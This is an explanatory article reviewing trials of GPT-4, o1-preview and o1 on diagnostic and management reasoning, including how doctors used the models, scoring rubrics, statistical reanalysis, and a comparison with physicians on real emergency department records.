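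The cases came from Grey Matters, a series on the American College of Physicians podcast *Core IM* about decisions that have no clear right answer. One example in the paper is a 2-centimeter nodule found by chance in the lung of a hospital patient. A nodule of that size in the upper lung has a high chance of being cancer, but the best plan also depends on the patient. Someone who is unlikely to come back might get an immediate biopsy, someone reluctant to have an invasive procedure might get a scan instead, and someone with a limited life expectancy might need only repeat imaging.

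One case in the trial involves a 72-year-old who develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, after gallbladder removal. The doctor has to choose the first tests, decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner, and plan the monitoring after the patient goes home. The blood thinner is a difficult choice because it lowers the risk of stroke but can cause bleeding, a particular concern soon after surgery. The rubric for this case has 23 points, and the paper includes a strong answer that scored 21 and a weak one that scored 8. Doctors received each case in sections and could not change earlier answers when new information arrived.

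A panel of five wrote the rubric for each case: one member of the study team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field. They revised it over several rounds until they agreed, which is called a modified Delphi process. The rubric awards points for every answer the panel thought reasonable and deducts none for wrong answers. Few people would write down all of the reasonable answers, so scores are low, and the authors stress that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

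Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Doctors with GPT-4 also spent about 119 seconds longer per case (17 to 221) than those without it, who averaged eleven and a half minutes. GPT-4 alone, run five times on each case, averaged 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors who used it. Its 7.3-point lead over the doctors without it was not statistically significant (−0.7 to 15.4).

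Some of the benefit may have come from longer answers. The preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, warned that length alone might explain the higher scores, because LLMs tend to write more than people do. In the published version, each extra 100 characters went with about 0.3 more points, and adjusting for length cut the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7 (0.7 to 6.7). This adjustment may be too strict, since an answer that covers more of what matters will also be longer. Adjusting for the extra time had less effect, leaving a benefit of 5.4 points.

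The rubric does not account for wrong answers, so it cannot show whether GPT-4 led doctors to give dangerous advice. Rodman therefore rated every response for possible harm, without knowing which group it came from. He judged harm to be at least moderately likely in 12.7% of responses from doctors with GPT-4 and 14.3% of those from doctors without it. The potential for severe harm was nearly the same (7.7% and 7.5%). Only one reviewer rated the responses, and the analysis was exploratory, but it found no sign that GPT-4 made the doctors' plans more dangerous.

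### Did GPT-4 help with management but not diagnosis?

| | Landmark cases (diagnosis) | Grey Matters cases (management) |
|---|---|---|
| Median score, doctors without GPT-4 | 74% | 34% |
| Median score, doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Median score, GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Effect of access on score (95% confidence interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Effect of access on time per case (95% confidence interval) | 82 seconds less (195 less to 31 more) | 119 seconds more (17 to 221 more) |

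The rubrics differ too much for scores to be compared between the two columns. The effects of GPT-4 access are easier to compare, and they differ less than they appear to, because the confidence interval from the diagnosis trial includes 6.5 points, the benefit found in the management trial. The management trial also had nearly twice as many doctors, so it was better able to detect a modest effect.

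Even in the management trial, GPT-4 seemed to help most with diagnosis. On questions that asked for a diagnostic decision, such as what might explain a lung nodule, doctors with GPT-4 scored 12.1 points higher (3.1 to 21.0). On questions about management decisions, they scored 6.1 points higher. The two trials therefore don't establish that GPT-4 helps doctors with management but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the trials, suggests that their results could differ because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring, or the way doctors interacted with the model.

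### Did the doctors use GPT-4 badly?

GPT-4's large lead over the doctors who used it appeared only in the diagnosis trial. Goh and colleagues suggested that prompting might explain the lead, since an LLM's output depends heavily on how the user words the request. The researchers had refined their prompt in advance, while 9 of the 25 doctors with access to GPT-4 had used it once or never before the trial. Chen read the chat logs and said, in the article reprinted by The Star, that many doctors treated GPT-4 like a search engine, asking questions such as "Is cirrhosis a risk factor for cancer?" Only a fraction, he said, realized they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer.

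If that was the problem, the doctors who did paste in the whole case should have scored higher. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, expected exactly that. They sorted the logs from both trials, 95 diagnosis cases and 158 management cases, by how much of the case the doctor had entered:

- **Copy-pasters** entered the whole case.
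- **Selective copy-pasters** entered the parts they thought relevant.
- **Summarizers** described the case in their own words.
- **Searchers** asked short questions.

Doctors most often copied the whole case into GPT-4 or used it to search, but no approach was associated with higher scores in either trial. Doctors who pasted in the whole case gave GPT-4 much the same information as the researchers did, yet they scored no better than doctors who typed a short question.

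This is evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but it does not rule out poor use. The doctors chose their own approach, and some may have pasted in the whole case because they found it hard, which would hide any benefit from doing so. The logs also did not allow a reliable comparison of the instructions doctors gave GPT-4. Experience with the tool may matter too. In the diagnosis trial, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 5 points among doctors who used it more than once a month and lowered them by 0.5 points among the others. Both confidence intervals include zero, so this is only weak evidence that experience helps.

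*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a second diagnosis trial, which changed how doctors used the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) counts the 50-doctor trial as the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, but that review excluded preprints. In the second trial, 70 doctors worked through the same six landmark cases with a customized GPT-4. A facilitator showed them how to paste in the case. One group saw GPT-4's opinion first. The other group wrote their own answers and entered them with the case, and GPT-4 then gave its opinion and summarized where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

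The doctors who answered before consulting GPT-4 averaged 75%, close to the 74% in the earlier trial, and rose to 82% after seeing its opinion. The doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion first averaged 85%. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group. Part of the rise from 75% to 82% could have come from looking at the case again, but a second look cannot explain the 85%, because those doctors answered only once.

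So doctors can get much closer to GPT-4's score when the software and instructions lead them to use it fully. The trial cannot show which change made the difference. The doctors also had more experience with generative AI, which 39% used every week, compared with 16% in the 2023 trial.

### Did they ignore its advice?

Rodman also read the logs from the first trial and reached a different explanation. He told the *New York Times* that doctors "didn't listen to AI" when it disagreed with them. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and was not involved, found this plausible because people tend to be overconfident when they think they are right.

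The evidence for this is weaker than the quotation suggests. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause. The analysis by Siden and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because they did not check whether GPT-4's replies to the doctors were accurate. A doctor who asked a short question about cirrhosis may never have received a better diagnosis to reject.

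In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did change their minds after GPT-4 gave a second opinion. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Of the remaining cases, 61 had no room to improve because they already had full marks for that part. The 12 lower scores suggest that some stubbornness is useful, since a doctor who accepts every suggestion will sometimes give up a better answer.

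Chen gave Stanford HAI another explanation, which has more to do with the test than with GPT-4. Once doctors feel they have the diagnosis, they may not "waste time or space" on writing out the steps. This is quite likely, because 15 of the rubric's 19 points were for the written argument and doctors had an hour to get through six cases. An LLM has no such reason to be brief. This probably explains part of the gap, but not everything GPT-4 can add. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a second opinion raised scores by an average of about 1.3 points out of 19, and nearly half of that gain came from the four points for the final diagnosis and next steps.

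### Did they defer to it?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield drew almost the opposite conclusion from the management cases. The *Science* paper repeated the medians from that trial because Brodeur and colleagues had reused its scores to judge o1-preview (median 86%). In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (April 2026), Xing compared the three medians: 34% for doctors without GPT-4, 41% for doctors with it, and 42% for GPT-4 alone. Because the last two are so close, Xing suggested that doctors "may unconsciously defer to the AI's answer" instead of thinking for themselves.

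The medians fit that reading but don't establish it, because two groups can have the same median while writing quite different answers. Detecting deference would require comparing what each doctor wrote with the output GPT-4 had just given them. Deference also doesn't explain the diagnosis trial, where doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%. If they had simply copied its answers, they should have scored close to 92%.

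The interviews by Siden and colleagues are also evidence against deference. The 22 doctors they interviewed generally disliked GPT-4's answers to management questions, which they found too broad or not specific enough to the patient and setting, and said they relied more on their own experience. In the trial, two to five doctors did not consult GPT-4 at all on each management case. However, Xing suggested that doctors might defer unconsciously, which interviews might well miss.

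Everett and colleagues found better evidence that the order of opinions matters. Doctors who saw GPT-4's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second (1.1 to 16). The authors suspect that doctors are easier to persuade before they have settled on an answer. Seeing GPT-4's opinion first helped on these cases because GPT-4 was usually right, but it would do harm where GPT-4 was wrong.

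The doctors' answers influenced GPT-4 too, even though it was instructed to analyze each case independently before considering them. When GPT-4 received the doctor's answers with the case, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it received only the case. Asking doctors to answer first may protect their independence, but GPT-4 won't give them an independent second opinion if they include their answers with the case.

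## What did the December 2024 preprint find when it tested o1-preview?

After the two trials in which doctors used GPT-4, the group went back to testing a model on its own. On 14 December 2024, Brodeur and colleagues posted the first version of their preprint, which reported o1-preview's results on the case sets from all five GPT-4 studies. On the management cases, o1-preview scored about twice as high as GPT-4. It also found more of the diagnoses in the published conferences and explained its reasoning more completely. The two models did about equally well on the landmark cases and most of the probability questions.

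### Reusing the earlier studies

For each case set, the researchers gave o1-preview the prompt from the earlier study, sometimes slightly adapted. Two physicians graded each of its roughly 370 answers on that study's scale, and the researchers compared these grades with those GPT-4 and the doctors had already received. The probability questions didn't need graders because a computer can measure how far an estimate is from the reference.

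| Cases | Graded answers from o1-preview | Measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published conferences also given to GPT-4 | 70 | Exact or very close diagnosis on the list | 88.6% | 72.9% | – |
| NEJM Healer teaching cases | 80 | Perfect R-IDEA score | 97.5% | 58.8% | Attendings 35.0%, residents 22.2% |
| Grey Matters cases | 5 | Median score | 86% | 42% | 34% |
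| Landmark cases | 6 | Median score | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The number of answers varies greatly from row to row. A study with 70 or 80 answers can detect a moderate advantage, but one with five or six can detect only a very large one.

### Three percentages for the published conferences

The researchers used all 143 diagnostic conferences from 2021 to September 2024, including the 70 from the GPT-4 study. Kanjee and Rodman gave the same Bond score to 120 of the lists (84%), with a kappa of 0.66. They agreed more often than the graders had in 2023, perhaps because more lists contained the exact diagnosis, which takes less judgement to recognize than a near miss.

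The preprint has three different success rates for these cases.

| What counts as a success | o1-preview | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct diagnosis is first on the list | 52% of 143 cases | 39% of 70 cases |
| The correct diagnosis is anywhere on the list (Bond score 5) | 78.3% of 143 cases | 64% of 70 cases |
| The exact diagnosis or something very close is on the list (Bond score 4 or 5) | 88.6% of 70 cases | 72.9% of the same 70 cases |

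So in about a quarter of the cases, o1-preview listed the right disease but ranked another one first. One was the patient infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. GPT-4 had listed other skin infections and scored 3. o1-preview's first choice, anthrax, was also wrong, but the right infection came third on its list, so it scored 5. The preprint gives this as an example of a case that o1-preview diagnosed correctly.

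The 88.6% figure is higher than the 78.3% figure partly because it includes lists that scored 4. It also covers only the 70 older conferences. In *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues later added a fourth figure, 97.9% of all 143 cases, which also counts lists with a related diagnosis that might have helped.

Only the 88.6% and 72.9% figures compare the two models on the same cases. The increase in correct diagnoses ranked first, from 39% to 52%, may be just as real, but some of it could be because the 73 added conferences were easier.

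Comparisons with older software are looser still. A bar chart in the preprint compares o1-preview's 78.3% with the results of diagnostic programs going back to 2012. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (2022), one of the chart's sources, reports 68% for a program called Isabel, based on only 50 conference cases. Isabel's true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 81%, a range that includes o1-preview's result. However, Isabel can return up to 100 diagnoses for a patient, while the o1-preview lists printed in the preprint have seven or eight. It is harder to include the right disease in a short list, and a short list is more useful to a doctor.

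### A case GPT-4 missed

In one conference from 2021, the patient had anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease that can affect the skin, muscles and lungs. GPT-4 suggested Valley fever first, did not list the correct disease, and scored 0. o1-preview put the correct disease first and named the antibody that defines it. It put Valley fever third and lupus fourth, so the two models' lists partly overlapped.

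The conference appeared about two years before o1-preview's training data ended, so the model may have seen the answer.

### Testing the difference between the models

Of the 70 cases both models attempted, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 62 and GPT-4 in 51. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Brodeur and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, such as those of two models on the same case.

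The test counts only the cases on which one model succeeded and the other failed, because the rest cannot show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each would succeed on about half of the counted cases, and a very uneven split would be unlikely.

The preprint gives the p-value, 0.015, but not the split. It is possible to reconstruct one. The totals of 62 and 51 mean that o1-preview must have won 11 more of the disagreements than GPT-4 did, and a split of 14 to 3 gives the reported p-value. The full table would then look like this:

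| Reconstruction | GPT-4 succeeded | GPT-4 failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview succeeded | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| o1-preview failed | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 51 | 19 | 70 |

If b and c are the numbers of disagreements each model won, the version of the test that produces this result is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|14 − 3| − 1)² / 17 = 100 / 17 = 5.88,

which corresponds to p = 0.015. The −1 is a continuity correction, an adjustment for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. The statistical software R, which the researchers used, applies it by default.

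The *Science* paper splits the same 70 cases differently, with o1-preview doing better on 17, GPT-4 on 5, and the two tying on 48. These cannot be the numbers behind the test, since 17 and 5 differ by 12 instead of 11. The split is probably based on the full Bond scores, so a 5 beats a 4 even though the test counts both as successes.

The reported p-value may understate the evidence. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test would give a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The limit was 5%, but the version with the continuity correction averaged only 1.9%, so it is too cautious and will miss some real differences. The researchers advise against using it at all. Without the correction, a 14-to-3 split gives p = 0.008.

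So o1-preview's lead on these cases is unlikely to be due to luck. It is harder to rule out that the cases were in its training data, because all 70 were published before the training cutoff.

### Choosing the next test

After o1-preview listed its diagnoses, the researchers asked in the same conversation which diagnostic tests it would order next. Two physicians compared the answer with what the patient's doctors had done. A plan nearly identical to the real one scored 2. A plan that would have helped, or would have reached the diagnosis by another test, scored 1, and an unhelpful plan scored 0. The researchers left out seven cases in which the question did not apply.

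Of the other 136 plans, 87.5% scored 2, 11% scored 1 and 1.5%, or two plans, scored 0, meaning they were unhelpful. One of those two was for a patient with encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function, whose doctors had found high ammonia in her blood. o1-preview's plan listed 20 tests and assessments, including a skin biopsy and a screen for heavy metals, but no ammonia test.

A plan could be very long and still score well. For a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the doctors began with a CT scan of the small intestine. o1-preview listed about 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy and blood tests for Lyme disease and leptospirosis, and proposed consultations with four kinds of specialist. The plan scored 1 because it included other ways to find Crohn's disease, such as a colonoscopy with biopsies. The scale doesn't deduct points for unnecessary tests, so the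 87.5% shows how often o1-preview named the right tests and is little help in judging whether a doctor should order everything on its list.

The two graders agreed on 86% of the plans, but their kappa was only 0.28 because nearly all the scores were the same. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Two people assigning scores at random in the proportions above would still agree about 78% of the time, mostly because both would usually give a 2, and 86% is not far above that. The disagreements also matter more than the 86% suggests, because they must have fallen among the few plans that at least one grader thought less than perfect.

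### Written reasoning and dangerous diagnoses

On the Healer cases, o1-preview earned a perfect R-IDEA score on 78 of 80 responses. It scored significantly higher than GPT-4, the attendings and the residents (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The graders gave the same score to 79 of the 80 responses.

o1-preview improved on GPT-4 by being more consistent. GPT-4 lost at least a point on about two in five responses, while o1-preview almost never did. Later models have practically no room to improve on this scale.

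The preprint does not report how many of o1-preview's responses contained incorrect reasoning, a count the 2024 study gave for GPT-4. So it is unclear whether o1-preview made fewer mistakes of the kind GPT-4 made about breathlessness and heart attacks.

At triage, o1-preview's differential included a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, compared with 67% for both GPT-4 and the residents and 50% for the attendings. None of its leads was statistically significant, partly because the comparison covered only 18 cases and the results varied a lot between them. In a quarter of the cases, o1-preview included 62% or less. If a case has only two or three cannot-miss diagnoses, missing one lowers the score by a half or a third. The researchers also compared every pair of groups, so they used a stricter threshold for significance.

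The 92% is encouraging, but the study was too small to establish an improvement on arguably the most important measure for triage safety.

### The management cases

The largest gain was on the five Grey Matters cases, where o1-preview's median score was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4. The middle half of o1-preview's scores ranged only from 82% to 87%.

On the 23-point rubric for the atrial fibrillation case, 86% would be about 20 points, close to the score of the strong answer that the management trial published. The unaided doctors' median of 34% would be about 8 points, the same as the weak answer's score.

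To compare the groups, Brodeur and colleagues used a linear mixed-effects model, as the two trials had done. It treats each score as a sum:

score = average for the group + effect of the case + effect of the individual + unexplained variation

The researchers want to know how the group averages differ. The case term allows for some cases being harder than others. The individual term accounts for each doctor answering several cases, since a strong doctor will tend to do well on all of them. Without it, the analysis would treat five answers from one doctor as if they came from five doctors. The analysis counted o1-preview and GPT-4 as one individual each.

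o1-preview scored an estimated 49.0 points above doctors with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 66.3), 42.5 points above doctors with GPT-4 (25.2 to 59.8), and 41.6 points above GPT-4 alone (22.9 to 60.4). It answered each case only once, but even the low end of each interval is a substantial lead.

It is less certain what o1-preview was better at. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* had warned that long answers might score higher on these rubrics. The pseudonymous blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), argues that this inflated o1-preview's lead over doctors. Length alone probably doesn't explain the lead over GPT-4. At the rate found in the management trial, about 0.3 points per extra 100 characters, o1-preview would have needed nearly 14,000 extra characters per case, or more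 than 2,000 words, to gain 42 points. This is only a rough check, because the relationship may not hold for such long answers and the preprint does not give the length of o1-preview's.

### A 20-point lead that was not significant

On the six landmark cases, o1-preview's median score was 97%, and the middle half of its scores ran from 95% to 100%. If the rubric had 19 points, these figures suggest that o1-preview got full marks on three cases and lost one point on at least two of the others. The two graders, Rodman and Kanjee, agreed only moderately on the total scores (kappa 0.42).

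In the mixed-effects model, o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but the confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, and the p-value was 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. o1-preview scored 18.6 points higher than doctors with GPT-4 (confidence interval −2.0 to 39.3).

The intervals are wide because o1-preview gave only six answers, one for each case. Goh and colleagues planned the original trial assuming that individual scores would have a standard deviation of 16.2 points. An average of six such scores has a standard error of 16.2 ÷ √6, or 6.6 points, which gives a margin of about 13 points either way, but the actual margin was almost 21. Much of the rest probably comes from counting o1-preview as one individual. The analysis allows for the possibility that an individual is unusually good or bad across all the cases, and with only one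 individual in a group, this uncertainty does not average out. The estimate for the doctors was much more reliable because it came from 119 cases completed by 25 people.

GPT-4's result on the same cases shows how much the number of answers matters. Its lead was smaller, at 16 points, but three runs produced 18 answers, which narrowed the interval enough to make the lead significant. Running o1-preview three times would have added only 12 answers to grade and might well have settled the question. The management comparison was nearly as imprecise, with a margin of about 17 points, but the 49-point lead was much larger than that margin.

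o1-preview led the doctors by 20 points on these cases, so Brodeur and colleagues' statement that it "performed comparably" is a poor description. The difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the two groups were equal, a distinction Sánchez makes about the original trial. The data are compatible with no advantage or with one of 40 points, and the best single estimate is that o1-preview did considerably better.

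"Comparably" fits the comparison with GPT-4 somewhat better. o1-preview was 4.4 points ahead, with an interval from −19.0 to 27.7. GPT-4's median was already 92%, so o1-preview could not have done much better on these cases, even with many more answers.

### Estimating probabilities

The researchers gave o1-preview each of the five probability questions 100 times, as Rodman and colleagues had done with GPT-4. They concluded that the two models performed similarly, except on the exercise stress test. The table shows the average error of each model's estimates, in percentage points. It covers four diseases because the preprint's own table omits the question about the unnamed disease.

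| Disease | Before the test: o1-preview | GPT-4 | After a positive result: o1-preview | GPT-4 | After a negative result: o1-preview | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 31.6 | 39.5 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| Breast cancer | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cardiac ischemia | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 56.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Urinary tract infection | 13.8 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 87.8 | 1.8 | 7.3 |

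o1-preview had the smaller error in 10 of the 12 comparisons, so "similarly" is slightly ungenerous. But most of the differences are small next to the errors that remain.

The exception was the stress test. After a positive result, o1-preview's median estimate rose from 5% to 10.9%, while GPT-4's had risen from 3% to 69%. Using the likelihood ratios of 2.03 to 2.65 from the panel of Morgan and colleagues, an estimate of 5% should rise to between 10% and 12%, so o1-preview's change was almost exactly right. After a negative result, its estimate fell to 2%, whereas GPT-4's had gone up. GPT-4 did better only on the estimate before the test, where its 3% was within the reference range of 1% to 4.4% and o1-preview's 5% was just above it.

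o1-preview's step-by-step method did not help much with pneumonia, even though updating a probability is a calculation. The reference ranges for that case imply that a positive chest X-ray has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. o1-preview's median estimate before the X-ray was 70%, already far too high, and a ratio of 2.6 should have raised it to about 86%. It rose to 94.9%, which implies a ratio of about 8. With the mammogram, o1-preview updated too little. Its estimate before the test was accurate, at 0.3%, but a positive result raised it only to 2.8%, a ratio of just under 10, when the panel's range was 13 to 33. So o1-preview gave the right weight to one test result, but too much to the X-ray and too little to the mammogram.

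The misleading label also threw off o1-preview in the case of the man who had bacteria in his urine but no infection that needed treating. After a positive culture, its median estimate was 90%, the same as GPT-4's, while the reference was at most 8.3%. The clinicians' average error on that question was 62.2 points, lower than either model's.

In the abstract of the first version, Brodeur and colleagues report no improvement in probabilistic reasoning or in differential diagnosis at triage, where they counted the cannot-miss diagnoses.

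## How was the model compared with doctors on real emergency patients?

In the first version of the preprint, someone had written every case and chosen what to include. In the second version, from May 2025, Brodeur and colleagues added a sixth experiment using the hospital records of real emergency patients. At three points in each visit, two OpenAI models and two doctors read what was in the record and listed possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing which model or doctor had produced them. In the results published in *Science*, o1 listed the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 51 of 76 patients at triage, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors.

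Buckley considers this the "most important" of the study's six experiments, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients*. Rodman recalls in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* that he thought it would be fun to try but "wouldn't work that well".

### The patients

The researchers randomly picked 80 cases from a two-week period at Beth Israel, all involving patients admitted from the emergency department to general medicine or the medical intensive care unit. The sample therefore leaves out people who went home from the emergency department or straight to surgery. The team could not retrieve the data for one case, so the preprint covers 79. The *Science* paper covers 76, and its percentages are within about three points of the preprint's.

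Journals publish conference cases because the diagnosis is difficult or instructive, whereas a random sample contains whatever illnesses brought people to the hospital in those two weeks, including common ones. The hospital records were also private, so o1 is very unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data, which was a concern with the conference cases.

The visits were already over when the models read about them, and the experiment had no effect on anyone's care.

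### What the record held at each touchpoint

The first touchpoint was triage, where a nurse decides how quickly a doctor needs to see the patient. The second was the emergency physician's evaluation, and the third was admission to the ward or intensive care. The preprint lists the data the researchers took from the electronic health record for each touchpoint.

| Touchpoint | Data from the record |
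|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, chief complaint, presumptive diagnosis, the nurse's note, an acuity number (how urgent the case is), means of arrival, first vital signs |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | History of the illness, physical examination, the doctor's medical decision-making, laboratory results, imaging reports |
| Admission | Chief complaint, history of the illness, physical examination, the admitting team's assessment and plan |

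Residents wrote many of the notes at the second and third touchpoints. When they did, the researchers also included the supervising attending's account of the history, examination and reasoning.

The model received the notes as the staff had written them. "We didn't pre-process the data at all," Rodman says in *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data*, a news report on the published study. Nobody summarized the notes, removed irrelevant findings or rewrote phrases that gave the answer away. For the landmark cases, by contrast, Goh and colleagues had modernized the laboratory reports and replaced telltale terms.

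The records were unedited but fairly short, because they covered only the start of a hospital stay. Rodman acknowledges in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the AI would probably have done less well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in the hospital.

The inputs also contained other people's diagnostic thinking. Even the triage input had a field for a presumptive diagnosis. The emergency physician's decision-making section usually explains what the doctor suspects and why, and an admission note's assessment and plan often names the disease the team is treating. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, stresses this in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* on You Can Know Things. The model worked from information that the emergency team had already gathered. It did not interview or examine anyone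 or choose any tests.

### Who gave the second opinions

The two models were o1 and GPT-4o. In the experiments on published and teaching cases, the researchers had used o1-preview through OpenAI's standard developer interface. They ran o1 through a private connection on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, probably because patient records need more protection than journal articles.

Press accounts often confuse o1 with o1-preview. Smithsonian magazine says the researchers gave real hospital records to "a preview version" of o1. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* names o1-preview as the model in the study, although it correctly refers to o1 when describing the emergency cases. The difference matters because the paper reports no emergency results for o1-preview and no conference results for o1, so it does not show that either model did well on both.

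The models were compared with two attending physicians who were board-certified in internal medicine. Neither was an emergency physician. They received the same data as the models and wrote their own differential diagnosis for each patient at each touchpoint. In the preprint, each doctor wrote 237 lists, covering 79 patients at three touchpoints.

All four were giving a second opinion on paper. They could not ask the patient a question or order another test, and they didn't have to decide what to do next. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that said the AI had outperformed doctors "in emergency room decisions". He told the Science Media Centre that the task was to generate a differential diagnosis as a second opinion, which is different from making decisions in real time or managing a patient.

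### Establishing the true diagnosis

A published conference ends with a confirmed diagnosis, but a hospital record may not. The diagnosis on the day of admission can turn out to be wrong, and sometimes the decisive result arrives after the patient has gone home. Kanjee and Rodman therefore each read the whole record for every case, including follow-up visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. They worked independently and then met to settle their disagreements. (You Can Know Things mentions only one reviewer, but the preprint describes two.)

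This gave them information that none of the doctors or models being compared had. It also means the answer key depends on the judgement of two doctors, who later scored the lists against it.

### Hiding who wrote each list

In a differential diagnosis, a doctor might type "PE", while an LLM might write "pulmonary embolism" and add a paragraph about it. Anyone grading the two would soon know which was which, and might favor one. GPT-4's longer answers had caused a related problem with the teaching cases.

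The researchers dealt with this by reducing every answer to a plain list:

1. A regular expression, which is a search pattern for text, picked out the individual diagnoses from the written answer.
2. An LLM running on the team's own computers spelled out the abbreviations, so that "PE" became "Pulmonary Embolism".
3. The diagnoses went back into a ranked list, cut off after the first five.

The limit of five diagnoses makes this a stricter test than the published conferences, where the models' lists were usually longer. In this test, neither the doctors nor the models could improve their chances by adding more diseases.

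Rewriting the answers could have changed their meaning, so Adrian Haimovich, an emergency physician on the team, compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals. He found that 99 had kept their meaning. In the other, the program had turned a differential diagnosis into a list of follow-up tests, and the team redid it by hand. If errors were equally common among the 845 or so lists he did not check, there would be about eight more across the four contestants, too few to have much effect on the results.

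### Could the raters tell who had written a list?

Kanjee and Rodman also guessed whether each list came from a human or an AI, with "can't tell" as an option. In the preprint, one rater chose "can't tell" for 83.5% of the lists and identified the source correctly for 14.8%. The other was right for 2.7%. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that the blinding was successful.

That is fair for the great majority of lists. But the first rater guessed wrong on only 1.7% of lists, so about nine in ten of this rater's guesses were right. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, because half the lists came from humans and half from AI. This rater still identified the source of roughly one list in seven, perhaps from the choice of diseases or how specific the names were.

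The second rater's guesses look more like chance. The preprint reports that this rater chose "can't tell" for 84.6% of lists, which would mean most of the rater's guesses were wrong. However, *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* gives a range of 84% to 94% for the two raters in the published version. If the second rater's true figure was about 94%, about half of the rater's few guesses were right.

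The raters never saw o1's original wording, only lists from which the researchers had deliberately removed the style. Their uncertainty therefore can't show that o1's outputs were "stylistically indistinguishable" from human ones, although the same news report treats it as a sign that they were.

Favoritism by the two raters is unlikely to explain much of the result. They had to agree on a final score for each list, and an exact diagnosis is fairly easy to recognize whoever wrote it.

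### Scoring the lists

The raters used the Bond score again, and a list counted as a success if it scored 4 or 5. In the preprint, they graded 945 lists. There would have been 948, one from each of the four participants for each of 79 patients at three touchpoints, but two answers were missing from Physician 1 and one from o1. The researchers gave each missing answer a 0.

An invented patient shows how the scoring works. A 67-year-old man with diabetes arrives by ambulance after a week of back pain. Two days later, an MRI scan confirms the final diagnosis of a spinal epidural abscess, a pocket of pus that can press on the spinal cord. One doctor and one model each give an opinion.

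At triage, the nurse has recorded a temperature of 38.2 °C, a fast pulse and a presumptive diagnosis of kidney infection. The doctor types "pyelo, stone, PNA, strain, vertebral osteo". The raters see this rewritten as pyelonephritis (a kidney infection), kidney stone, pneumonia, muscle strain and vertebral osteomyelitis (an infection of the bones of the spine). The list scores 4 because vertebral osteomyelitis is very close to the actual diagnosis. The two infections often occur together, and the same scan would find both.

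The model writes a paragraph on each of seven conditions, with vertebral osteomyelitis sixth. The program keeps only the first five. These are mostly urinary tract and lung infections, which would not lead anyone to scan the spine, and the raters give the list a 2.

| Touchpoint | New information in the record | Doctor's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Fever, fast pulse, back pain | 4 | 2 |
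| Emergency physician's evaluation | Normal urine, high white cell count, tenderness over the spine | 4 | 5 |
| Admission | Plan: "MRI spine, rule out epidural abscess" | 5 | 5 |

At the second touchpoint, the doctor ranks vertebral osteomyelitis first and the model ranks the abscess third. The model scores 5, better than the doctor's 4, but both scores count as successes, and the position of a diagnosis in the list makes no difference. At admission, both the doctor and the model name the abscess, which is unsurprising because the admitting team's plan mentions it. In total, the doctor has three successes and the model has two.

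### The results for 76 patients

The table gives the number of patients for whom each contestant's list scored 4 or 5 in the *Science* paper.

| Contestant | Triage | Emergency physician's evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 (67.1%) | 55 (72.4%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| Physician 1 | 42 (55.3%) | 47 (61.8%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Physician 2 | 38 (50.0%) | 40 (52.6%) | 53 (69.7%) |

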